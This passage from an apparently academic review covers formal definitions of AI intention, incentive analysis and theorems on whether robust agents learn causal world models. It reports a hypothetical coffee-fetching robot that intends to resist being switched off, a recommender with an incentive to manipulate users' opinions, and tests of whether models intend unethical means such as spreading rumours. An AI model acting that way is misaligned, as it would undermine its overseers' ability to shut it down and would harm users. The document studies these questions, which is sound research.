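Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the guarantee and the minimal set but apply them directly to outcomes. In their simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that another action would also cause it would make that other action just as good for the agent. More formally, take an agent that follows policy π and could have followed another policy, π′. It intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y if

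E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with Y held at the values that π would give it],

and no smaller set passes the same test. The left side is the average utility that the agent expects from what it does. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the alternative came with those outcomes thrown in. A single outcome counts as intended if it belongs to such a set.

Ward and colleagues give no figures for the arson case, so the ones here are invented. The garage is worth 60 and the insurer pays 100, so Bob gains 40 by burning it and nothing by leaving it alone. He doesn't care about Alice's car.

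| What would happen anyway | Bob's gain if he doesn't light the fire | At least 40? |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays him | 100 | Yes |
| The garage burns down and the insurer pays for it | 40 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 0 | No |
| The insurer pays him and Alice's car is destroyed | 100 | Yes |

So Bob intends to get the payment, and he also intends the garage to burn, since that is how he gets it. He doesn't intend the loss of the car. The payment and the loss of the car pass the test together, but the payment passes without the loss of the car, so the pair is not minimal.

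The minimality condition sometimes leads to strange results. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each to her, and studying lowers her total by 1. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would be too, and she would stop studying, so the grades alone pass the test. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study, because she would have 19 with studying and 10 without. The definition therefore implies that she intends to get the grades but not the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, which separates the means from the end. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition, so their definition seems to need the same fix.

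The full definition also accounts for luck. Suppose a spy sends false directions to enemy submarines to lead them into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. If it lies to the east, the spy intends them to go east, and if it lies to the west, he intends them to go west. But if the signal never arrives and a submarine wanders into the mines by chance, the spy gets what he wanted without intentionally causing it. The definition therefore guarantees an outcome only in particular circumstances, and that set of circumstances must also be minimal.

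### A viewer who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues use one example to show two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition, which says that an agent intends the best outcome it thinks possible. A program recommends videos and gets a reward when the user watches. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest possible reward, but the program can't influence whether this happens. By this definition, the program intends the user to fall asleep and doesn't intend the user to watch while awake, even though that was the only reason it chose the video.

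The newer definition avoids both faults. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. In Halpern's terminology, a decision is an "actual cause" of an outcome if, roughly, the outcome would not have happened without it. So an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that would happen under every policy available to it.

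The newer definition may go slightly too far. In a well-known example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, Jones poisons Smith's drink. If he hadn't, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. Suppose Jones knows this for certain. Smith dies whatever Jones does, so on the newer definition Jones doesn't intentionally cause his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Jones, in this case, bears no blame for the death but does intend to kill Smith, which seems closer to what most people would say about a poisoner. A modeller could get that answer by treating death by poison and death by shooting as different outcomes, but the result would then again depend heavily on the choice of variables.

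Both definitions make intention depend on what the agent believes. In a story from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, gets so nervous on the way that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Ward and colleagues model this with a graph of the world as Louis sees it, in which the uncle and the pedestrian are two people. Under this model, Louis did not intentionally cause either one's death.

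### What a court would need

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, works from the criminal law of common-law countries such as England to a list of things that a definition of intent should get right. Ward and colleagues check their definition against seven of them:

| Requirement | Reason or example | Does the newer definition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its action could cause the result | This rules out freak accidents | Yes |
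| The result need not be likely | Otherwise people could attempt long-shot crimes freely | Yes |
| The agent's own estimate counts | The police sell a bomber a fake, which he thinks is real | Yes |
| Intent doesn't depend on success | A real bomb fails to go off | Yes |
| Whoever intends an end intends the necessary means | A man who bombs a plane for the insurance intends to destroy the plane | Yes |
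| Near-certain side effects can count as intended | The same man knows that the passengers will die | No |
| Intending a future result takes a commitment to act | This separates an intention from a possible plan | Yes |

The fourth "yes" needs a little interpretation, because the definition covers outcomes that an agent intentionally causes, and a bomber whose bomb fails has not caused the outcome. His intention concerns the circumstances in which, as far as he knew, the bomb would work.

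The one "no" is deliberate, because Ward and colleagues define what lawyers call direct intent, which requires the agent to want the result. Lawyers also recognise oblique intent, which covers results that the agent doesn't want but knows to be almost certain. Ashton's bomber plants an unreliable bomb, with a 10% chance of exploding (an invented figure). The passengers' deaths are far from certain when he plants it, but almost certain if it explodes as he wants. Ashton holds that this is enough for the bomber to obliquely intend murder. Under the definition of direct intent, the passengers are in the same position as Alice's car.

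This omission matters for AI because a developer who checked only for direct intent could approve a system that harmed people whenever harming them was a by-product of the quickest way to finish a task. In a second paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton warns that a narrow definition can let unacceptable outcomes count as unintended side effects. The paper adds oblique intent to two existing formal accounts, in a form that doesn't require anyone to know the agent's utility function. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with side effects separately, through a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. It measures how much more likely the action made the outcome than some alternative would have, and it is lower if the alternative was burdensome. Bob made the loss of the car certain and could have left his matches in the drawer without effort,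 so his blame for the loss is close to 1 even though he didn't intend it.

Ashton's own definition of direct intent seems to err in the opposite direction. It requires that the agent could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. But the aim can be implicit, in which case it is enough that some other action was less likely to cause the result. Read literally, this means Bob directly intends to destroy Alice's car, because leaving the garage alone would have been less likely to destroy it. Ashton defends the clause as what courts do when they can't know what a defendant was thinking, and gives the example of someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head. The clause fits that case, but it leaves very few cases that only oblique intent would cover.

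### Incentives on a diagram

Designers would like to know what a system will try to control before they build it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to read this off an influence diagram. They say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it would matter to the agent's utility to choose how its decision affects X, independently of how the decision affects everything else. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some decision d such that

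E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where X_d is the value that X would have taken under d, and U_{X_d} is the utility that results when X alone takes that value.

The test checks whether the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that no incentive can exist without such a path, and that when there is a path, an incentive exists for at least some choice of the numbers in the diagram. Ward and colleagues prove the same two results for intention.

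The conditions are the same because guaranteeing an outcome can make a difference only if the outcome meets both. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X takes the same value whatever the agent does, and guaranteeing that value changes nothing. If no path leads from X to the utility, guaranteeing X has no effect on the utility. In both cases, the minimality condition removes X from the set. It removes Alice's car, for example, because no arrow leads from the car to Bob's utility.

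An agent can still have a control incentive on an outcome without intending it, because the incentive exists wherever control would help or hurt the agent, whereas an intention is part of why the agent chose its policy. Suppose the fire also destroys Bob's own shed, worth, say, 5. Bob has a control incentive on the shed, since he would be 5 better off if the fire spared it. But he doesn't intend to destroy it, because if the shed were going to be lost anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him −5, and he would still prefer the 35 he gets from arson.

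The link is useful because many AI safety researchers worry about intended means. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot that, to fetch coffee, has to get beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could leave it out, so it intends all of them, including staying switched on.

Everitt and colleagues apply their test to a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system has an incentive to change those opinions, perhaps by making the user angrier and easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. In the new diagram, the posts still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions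 to the reward, so the incentive is gone and the design looks safe.

Kenton and colleagues showed that this verdict depends on where the model of the user came from, which the diagram leaves out. Suppose angry posts make people click on more angry posts. If engineers trained the model on records of past clicks, the records reflect that effect, the model gives angry posts high scores, and the recommender learns to show them. If people's opinions didn't shift that way, the records, the scores and the recommender's policy would all be different. In a mechanised causal graph, this dependence appears as a chain of arrows from how people's opinions change, through how the system calculates its reward, to its policy. The system is adapting to how it influences people, which the new design should have prevented.

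Everitt and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They wrote that the prediction must concern the original user and not include the effects of earlier posts, and they suggested training the model on how many clicks each post would get on its own. The design may well be safe with a model trained this way. But the influence diagram is the same with or without this training, so an analysis based on the diagram judges both versions safe when only one should be. Ward and colleagues' condition for intention uses the same paths, so it can't distinguish the two versions either.

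### Inferring intentions from behaviour

This definition requires us to know an agent's beliefs and utility, which we usually don't know for a trained neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a version based on behaviour alone. Like Kenton and colleagues, they treat a system as something that responds to each change in its environment with a policy. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when somebody guarantees that outcome. As before, if several outcomes must be guaranteed together, only the smallest set that has this effect counts as intended.

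They prove that this matches the definition based on beliefs and utility under two conditions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning it follows the best policy under every possible intervention. It must also prefer its policy to the alternative only if its policy is strictly better.

The proof relies on the fact that guaranteeing the outcomes a policy would have produced does not change how good that policy is. If an optimal system switches to an alternative once those outcomes are guaranteed, the alternative must now be at least as good as the original policy, so the inequality holds. Conversely, if the inequality holds, the alternative is at least as good, and a system that keeps a policy only when it is strictly better will switch.

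No real system is robustly optimal, and without that condition the behavioural test is very broad. Ward and colleagues say that it may ascribe intentions to anything that adapts when its environment changes, and that doing so is more appropriate the better the system fits the description of a rational agent.

They first applied the test to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the original training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of a program trained on those levels, it ran on to the end as before. Guaranteeing the coin made no difference, so it hadn't intended to get the coin, although its developers had rewarded it for nothing else. A second program had trained on levels with the coin in many different places. It took the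 coin and no longer headed for the end of the level, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin. (Strictly, the result for the first program shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. To rule it out as one reason among several, the researchers would have had to try guaranteeing it together with every other outcome.)

They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced. These were single demonstrations, not a systematic experiment. In one of them, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to treat the problem alone. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get emergency help.

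In another demonstration, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned bananas unprompted, but kept going if the user mentioned apples, so it intended the user to say "banana", not "apple". When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys first and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey", so it was pursuing "monkey" as a means.

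Ward and colleagues also report a case in which the test gives a doubtful result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate some dangerous instructions from French into English, and it did. When the user made the same request but added, in plain English, that they already knew how to make what the instructions described, GPT-4 refused. Guaranteeing that the user had the knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so by the test it had intended to provide that knowledge.

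They give two readings of this. On the first, GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named it, just as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. In that case, the test gives the wrong answer, because the researchers' model of the situation differed from GPT-4's. On the second, GPT-4 already knew what it was translating, and when the user named it, the balance changed between two goals GPT-4 had learned in training, being helpful and avoiding harm. It may then have intended to inform the user in the first conversation.

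The added sentence guaranteed the outcome, but it also named the danger, which could itself change the reply. It was therefore not a clean intervention by Woodward's conditions. A useful control would have the user name the thing without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee would not be what changed its behaviour. That would remove the evidence for an intention to inform, though it wouldn't settle which reading is right.

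The demonstrations have a more general weakness, which Ward and colleagues partly acknowledge. Their definition depends on whether a system changes its policy, but in the demonstrations they compare the system's replies and assume that the policy has changed if the replies differ in meaning. A thermostat stops heating when somebody else has warmed the room. If we compared only its outputs, we would have to conclude that it intended the room to be warm, even though it followed the same rule throughout. The replies do show what GPT-4's behaviour depended on, which is useful to know about any system that gives advice.

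### Later tests and replies

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test within the year. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, they used GPT-4 to write sets of multiple-choice questions. In one, a user has a headache and the model can suggest options such as a painkiller, rest in a quiet room or alcohol. A second version then adds that the user has already taken a painkiller. A model gets a point for intending to help if it picks a helpful answer the first time and a different helpful one the second.

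The smallest models scored lowest, and models trained further for conversation scored higher than those trained only to predict text. GPT-4, two of Anthropic's Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral models had nearly perfect scores. Showing a model some worked examples first raised the large models' scores and lowered the small models' scores. The researchers attributed the small models' results to weaker reasoning, so the score measures ability as well as intention. A model that didn't understand why a second painkiller was pointless would lose the point even if it intended to help.

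The same researchers tested whether models intend unethical means to an end. The model has to help a user get a better job, and it can suggest either spreading rumours about the user's boss or talking openly about career hopes. In one version, the only suitable job is the boss's. In the other, other jobs are available. A model that chooses rumours only when they are needed counts as intending them as a means. Guessing would produce this pattern a quarter of the time, and several models scored about that. GPT-3.5 scored the highest and one of the Llama chat models the lowest. But that Llama model usually chose the unethical answer in both versions, so its low score was no sign of good character, and its advice is hardly safer.

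Ward and colleagues present these results as facts about patterns of behaviour, which they call character traits, and claim nothing about a model's inner states. That partly answers *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which criticises research on scheming by AI systems for describing its findings in terms of beliefs and goals that the findings often don't support. The paper adds that whether models have intentions at all is contested, since users can prompt one model to play many different roles. The banana case illustrates this dependence on prompts, because the intention came from the instructions and would have disappeared with them. On the behavioural definition, we can still say that the model had the intention while the instructions were in force, but a test under one prompt is weak evidence of what the model will intend under another.

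*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a practical problem. We can reasonably guess what animals are after, such as food or safety, but nobody is sure what drives a language model has, if it has any, so it is hard to know which outcomes to guarantee in the test. And the best evidence of an intention to deceive is an action that contradicts what somebody says, which a model that only produces conversation never provides. Models that also run code or send messages do, so the test should suit them better.

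*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the definition as part of a definition of deception, but applies it to a system's design, so that an outcome is intentional if it is the reason for the system's architecture. This moves the intention from the program to the people who designed it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead proposes a quantitative measure of intention. It notes that researchers still have no agreed formal definition, and that a standard textbook on multiagent systems called the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

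### Using goals in place of intent

Courts have so far tended to look for a human intention behind the machine. Ashton describes a case that the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate during a fault at the exchange Quoine, which cancelled the trades and argued that the contract was void because the other side knew of the mistake. The court reasoned that the programs involved were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so it considered what the programmer had known when he wrote the program months earlier. Nobody could show that he had expected buyers to accept such a price only by mistake, so the exchange lost.

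That reasoning works less well for systems that learn their behaviour. One possibility is to apply the legal definition to such systems directly. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses the legal scholar Antony Duff's definition, under which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning, so a program that has learned by trial and error to repeat whatever earned a reward might qualify, although the paper concedes that "belief" may be too strong a word for a program that has no model of its world.

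Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use a system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as evidence of how much care its makers took. Courts would then not need to ask whether the machine has a guilty mind. Mukherjee and Chang reject legal personhood for AI and aim to trace responsibility back to the people who built and used the system. They would treat a reward for getting round copyright protection as direct evidence that the developer specifically intended infringement. If a reward for keeping users engaged regardless of the consequences led to harmful content, it might instead point to recklessness or negligence.

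The developers rewarded the first CoinRun program for collecting coins, but it learned to run to the right. A reward function is good evidence of what the makers wanted, which is Mukherjee and Chang's main concern, but much weaker evidence of what the system ended up pursuing. If the two differ and somebody gets hurt, a court would have to rely on whether the makers could have foreseen the difference and how carefully they had tested for it.

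## Does pursuing goals well require an internal model of cause and effect?

A mouse that changes direction when the cheese moves behaves as if it knew how its choices lead to cheese. Most of the definitions so far rely on such behaviour and do not specify what happens inside the system. Ward and colleagues' main definition of intention is an exception because it refers to the agent's own causal model. If competent behaviour guaranteed such a model, an investigator could infer from a system's behaviour what it takes to be true.

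Researchers have long disagreed about whether pursuing goals well requires an internal model. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem called "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a machine can behave intelligently just by reacting to it. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and a regulator that always did the same thing could qualify. They prove a more precise result about agents that cope with change.

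### Regret under many changes

Regret is the expected utility that an agent loses by not following the best policy. On the ice, a mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time if it goes right and 30% if it goes left. A mouse that always goes left has a regret of 0.4. One that goes right nine times out of ten gets the cheese 66% of the time, so its regret is 0.04. MacDermott and colleagues had already suggested regret as a measure of how effectively an agent adapts to an intervention.

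In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent makes one decision in an environment of causally related variables, some of which it may not see. An experimenter can change any variable using a rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as fixing it or swapping its two values, and can also choose between such changes at random. The agent knows which change the experimenter has made and must respond without further training.

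If the agent has no regret after any of these changes, then according to the theorem its choices determine the complete causal model of everything that influences its utility, including the arrows and probabilities. If its regret is never more than some small δ, its choices determine an approximate model, which may omit some weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can work out low-regret policies from it.

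The result relies on several assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect any environment variable that matters to the utility. Labelling a photograph, for example, doesn't change what is in it.
- No single decision is best in every environment.
- The model includes every common cause of its variables, and the observer knows the utility function.
- The probabilities aren't finely tuned. A variable that affects how much the utility varies, but never its average, would leave no trace in the agent's choices.

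### Reading the odds off a mouse

The mouse example breaks the first assumption if the mouse's position is one of the variables, because its choice affects where it ends up. But we can describe the same game by replacing position with whether the mouse slips, which its choice doesn't affect. Whether the mouse gets the cheese then depends on its choice, whether it slips and where the cheese is.

Now the experimenter adds a twist. With probability r, they will dry the floor and put the cheese on the left, so that going left is certain to succeed. Otherwise the game goes ahead as usual. The mouse knows r, and its chances are

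going left: r + 0.3(1 − r)

going right: 0.7(1 − r).

These are equal when r/(1 − r) = 0.4, which gives r = 2/7, or about 0.29. An optimal mouse goes right when r is below that value and left when it is above. The gap between the two original success rates, 0.70 and 0.30, is also 0.4, so an observer who varies r and notes where the mouse switches can calculate the gap without seeing the ice or the cheese.

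The gap alone doesn't reveal how slippery the ice is or where the cheese usually is, because many combinations would produce it. To separate them, the experimenter fixes one variable at a time in the rounds without the sure reward:

| What the experimenter fixes | Mouse switches at r = | Gap, r/(1 − r) | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/7 | 0.4 | The two combined |
| The floor is always dry | 4/9 | 0.8 | The cheese is on the right 90% of the time |
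| The cheese is always on the right | 1/3 | 0.5 | The mouse keeps its footing 75% of the time |

The same method reveals the direction of cause and effect. Suppose the cheese is on the right on 95% of dry days but only 75% of icy ones. Perhaps the keeper looks at the floor before placing the cheese, or the cheese comes in a cold box that ices the floor more often when it stands on the left. A record of floors and cheese would look the same either way. But if the experimenter dried the floor every day, the cheese would be on the right 95% of the time in the first case and still 90% of the time in the second. A mouse that adapts perfectly would switch at 0.47 in the first case and 0.44 in the second.

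The general proof works backwards from the utility, using switching points to recover the probabilities for the utility's direct causes, then for the causes of those causes, and so on. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to control an outcome under all kinds of disturbance, an agent has to account for what affects the outcome and for what affects those causes.

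If the mouse is imperfect, the observer can estimate the gap only approximately. A mouse whose regret is never more than 0.05 must go right when r is below 0.25 and left when r is above 0.32, but it could switch anywhere in between. The observer would then estimate the gap to be between 0.33 and 0.47. If the mouse's regret could be as high as 0.4, it might go left every time, and the observer would learn very little. Richens and Everitt also tested their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated problems with two hidden variables and found that it could recover the hidden causal structure from behaviour.

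### Adapting without knowing in advance

The theorem doesn't imply that every agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense has a causal model. Their test gives the mouse time to relearn after each change, so the mouse could pass by starting from scratch each time, trying both directions and keeping whichever brought more cheese. Richens and Everitt allow for this case. If a system receives new data after a change, its old and new data together must contain the causal information, so the mouse could start each time without knowing how ice affects it.

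The paper's example of the harder task is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out what works. To make good decisions from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

The full theorem requires an agent to cope with every possible change to every relevant variable, though, and no doctor can do that. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove it. They also expected the theorem to hold without the first assumption. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version for agents whose actions do change their environment, such as a robot that moves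 around a factory and handles tools.

### Many goals in one world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025; listed in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*) proves a second theorem, which keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. Here, a world model is anything that gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state, to within a known error. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and unchanging probabilities, where the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

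The agent receives a goal and acts on it. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They prove that the agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

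√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

An observer extracts the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a mouse lands on the square it steps towards. The mouse must step right from the middle square 20 times, returning to the middle after each attempt. Before starting, it must press a red lever or a blue one. If it presses red, it achieves the goal by landing on the right-hand square at most k times. If it presses blue, it must land there more than k times. The true probability of landing there is 0.75. At k = 14, blue is the better bet, because the chance of 14 or fewer landings is 38%. At k = 15, the chance of 15 or fewer is 59%, so a perfect mouse changes to red. The procedure takes the value of k at which the mouse changes, subtracts a half and divides by 20, which gives an estimate of 0.725. More attempts make the estimate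 more precise, which is why agents that can pursue longer goals must encode more accurate models.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues goals only for its next step. The agent's choices can show which of two actions is more likely to work, but not how likely either action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even if these choices are perfect, they put no limits on any single transition probability.

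They tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. The extraction procedure saw only their choices. Its average errors included these:

| Depth of goals in the test | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
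|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer goals improve the result at first, but beyond about 50 steps the agent's lack of training limits it. The figures are hard to judge because their meaning depends on what the average covers. If it covers only outcomes that can happen, which have an average probability of at least 0.2, then 0.031 is a small error. But the paper's wording suggests that it covers all 20 states. In that case, guessing zero every time would give an average error of only 0.05, and the agents with 500 steps would yield a worse estimate.

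Each agent in the experiment learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it, so the experiment confirms only that an outsider can recover a model that is there. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent built without a model must have acquired one.

### How much of cause and effect?

Under the second theorem, an agent needs less causal knowledge than under the first. Suppose a mouse presses a lever, and a moment later a lamp and a bell both come on. To plan, the mouse needs to know only how likely each combination of lamp and bell is after it presses the lever. It doesn't need to know whether the lamp sets off the bell or the bell sets off the lamp, unless somebody might unscrew the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue new goals in an unchanged one.

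*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) places the second theorem on the ladder of seeing, doing and imagining. If we can treat the agent's actions as interventions, then its policy encodes answers to questions about doing. But it doesn't generally encode answers to questions about imagining, even if the agent is perfect. Suppose each of two levers delivers cheese half the time. A single coin toss might decide both results, so that they are always the same, or the results might always be opposite. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so a mouse that presses the left lever and gets nothing can't tell from those probabilities whether the right one would have worked.

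### Agents that are only roughly competent

The 2025 error bound applies even to an agent with half the best possible success rate, provided it reaches that rate on every goal of up to 2,000 attempts. Such an agent must encode the mouse's 0.75 to within about 0.014. An agent that fails completely at even one of those goals falls outside the theorem. All the agents in the experiment failed completely at some goals, but the extraction still worked reasonably well, which suggested that average performance might be enough.

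Nayebi proves a version for average performance, which also covers agents that choose partly at random. The proof relies on how much a wrong bet lowers the agent's success rate. If one side of a bet wins 90% of the time and the other 10%, an agent that loses only 5% of the best possible success rate can pick the wrong side at most 6% of the time. If the chances are 55% and 45%, it can pick the wrong side up to 27% of the time with the same loss. The agent's choices are therefore much better evidence of what it has learned when the odds are lopsided than when they are close.

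Nayebi's theorem covers imperfect agents, but it guarantees little about mediocre ones. In the 2025 theorem, longer goals eventually make the estimate as accurate as we like, whereas Nayebi's bound on the average error never falls below the agent's average regret. With a regret of 10%, the bound is 0.1, which in a world of 20 states is twice the average error of guessing zero every time. The bound becomes informative there only when average regret is well under 5%. This is less demanding than it sounds, since many of the bets concern things that never happen and are easy to get right.

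Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, still requires the agent to do well on every goal but extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The proof fails at one half because an agent could toss a coin on every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between just two sequences.

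Cifuentes acknowledges that extending the theorem to agents that can't fully see their surroundings has a strange consequence. If all the states look the same, an optimal agent for the goals in the proof makes its opening bet and then wanders at random until the required events have happened. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out. It still needs the right probabilities to bet well, so the theorem holds. But this result depends on setting goals in terms of states the agent can't observe, and on giving it unlimited time. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it might need to know nothing about the underlying world. Nayebi instead tests predictions of future observations, and proves that an agent that does well on them must remember the differences in its history that matter to those predictions. Nayebi also notes that no theorem can guarantee that an agent keeps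 track of differences its goals never test.

### Is an encoded model a belief?

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves that an agent's policy encodes a model. It doesn't prove, for example, that the agent uses the model to plan, and they write that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

An engineer could work out the mouse's best bet for every goal in the proof and print the answers in a book. A clockwork mouse that followed the book would bet perfectly, and an observer could recover the transition probabilities from its choices. The book therefore contains a world model in the theorem's sense, but it seems odd to say that the clockwork mouse believes anything about ice.

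One reply is that no real system could store such a book, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with their depth. A system that handled them all would have to compute its answers from something smaller, which would look more like a belief. That may be true of very general agents, but the argument relies on memory limits, which the theorems don't include. The proof also uses far fewer goals. With 20 states, 5 actions and 50 attempts, it uses about 100,000, and an ordinary computer could store that many answers.

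Dennett would object less to crediting the clockwork mouse with beliefs, since the intentional stance would reliably predict its bets. Some engineers apply the word "model" just as freely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people now use "world model" so broadly that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. In that sense, the theorems' conclusion is easier to accept but reveals less about what is inside the agent.

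The theorems also handle false beliefs poorly, because they assume that the agent does well in the real world and so recover roughly the truth. A mouse that thinks the cheese is on the right 60% of the time, when the real figure is 90%, would expect a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.4 and switch to the left at r = 1/11. An observer who assumed that the mouse was competent would misjudge the ice or the cheese. An observer who already knew the truth could work out the mouse's mistake, but only if they also knew what it wanted, because a well-informed mouse that disliked going right could switch at the same point.

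Richens and colleagues offer a variant of the theorem for such cases. If an agent has its own model and acts nearly optimally according to it, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. This is much closer to finding out what the agent believes. But it assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of the agent's own model of the world. Using that model rather than the facts matters most when the two differ, as when Louis didn't recognise his uncle. A perfectly robust agent would never make such a mistake, so the original theorems are most informative about agents for which we could have applied the definition using the facts alone.

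A stricter test of belief would examine the system's internal workings. If a system uses one stored estimate of where the cheese is for many goals, altering that estimate should change all the corresponding choices together. Researchers try this on neural networks, using probes to find the estimate. Richens and colleagues warn of circular reasoning, because a system that responds consistently to such alterations must already have a causal model. The warning applies to researchers who assume this consistency, but not to those who test for it by altering the estimate and observing the result. The clockwork mouse would fail the test, because changing one answer in its book would leave all the others unchanged.

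## Is a trained AI system an agent, or only the process that trained it?

A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is colder than 20 °C and off when it is warmer. Suppose somebody replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the wiring alone. When the room is cold, the thermostat turns the cooler on, and the cooler stays on as the room gets colder. Because the thermostat doesn't change its behavior even though its actions now have the opposite effect, it isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that created it.

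Under a causal account that defines agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects, the process that trains a program by reinforcement learning usually counts as an agent, but the trained policy generally doesn't. If engineers reverse the steering of a simulated car before training, training produces a policy that steers the other way. Once training ends, the policy no longer changes, so one that learned on a normal car will drive a reversed one off the road.

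This result is surprising because the policy drives the car. Kenton and colleagues admit that considering a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Origins also distinguish the thermostat from the rock in the pipe, since nobody shaped the rock to fit.

Calling a thermostat and its design process together an agent is not very informative, because the designers are people, who were already agents. Similarly, a carpenter would make chairs in a different shape if knees bent the other way, but calling the chair and the carpenter together an agent teaches us nothing about chairs. The claim is more informative for reinforcement learning, where an algorithm does the adapting. If the steering is reversed, the rewards fall and the algorithm changes the parameters, even if nobody notices the reversal.

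Language models first learn to predict text. At this stage, a model's guess affects only its score, not what the next word is. The training process would adapt if the scoring changed, but it has nothing else to adapt to. In the reinforcement learning that usually follows, outputs have other consequences, such as code running or crashing. On this account, reinforcement learning seems the more likely source of any tendency to aim at outcomes in the world, although a model that predicts people well will also imitate how they adapt.

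### Telling a model that the world has changed

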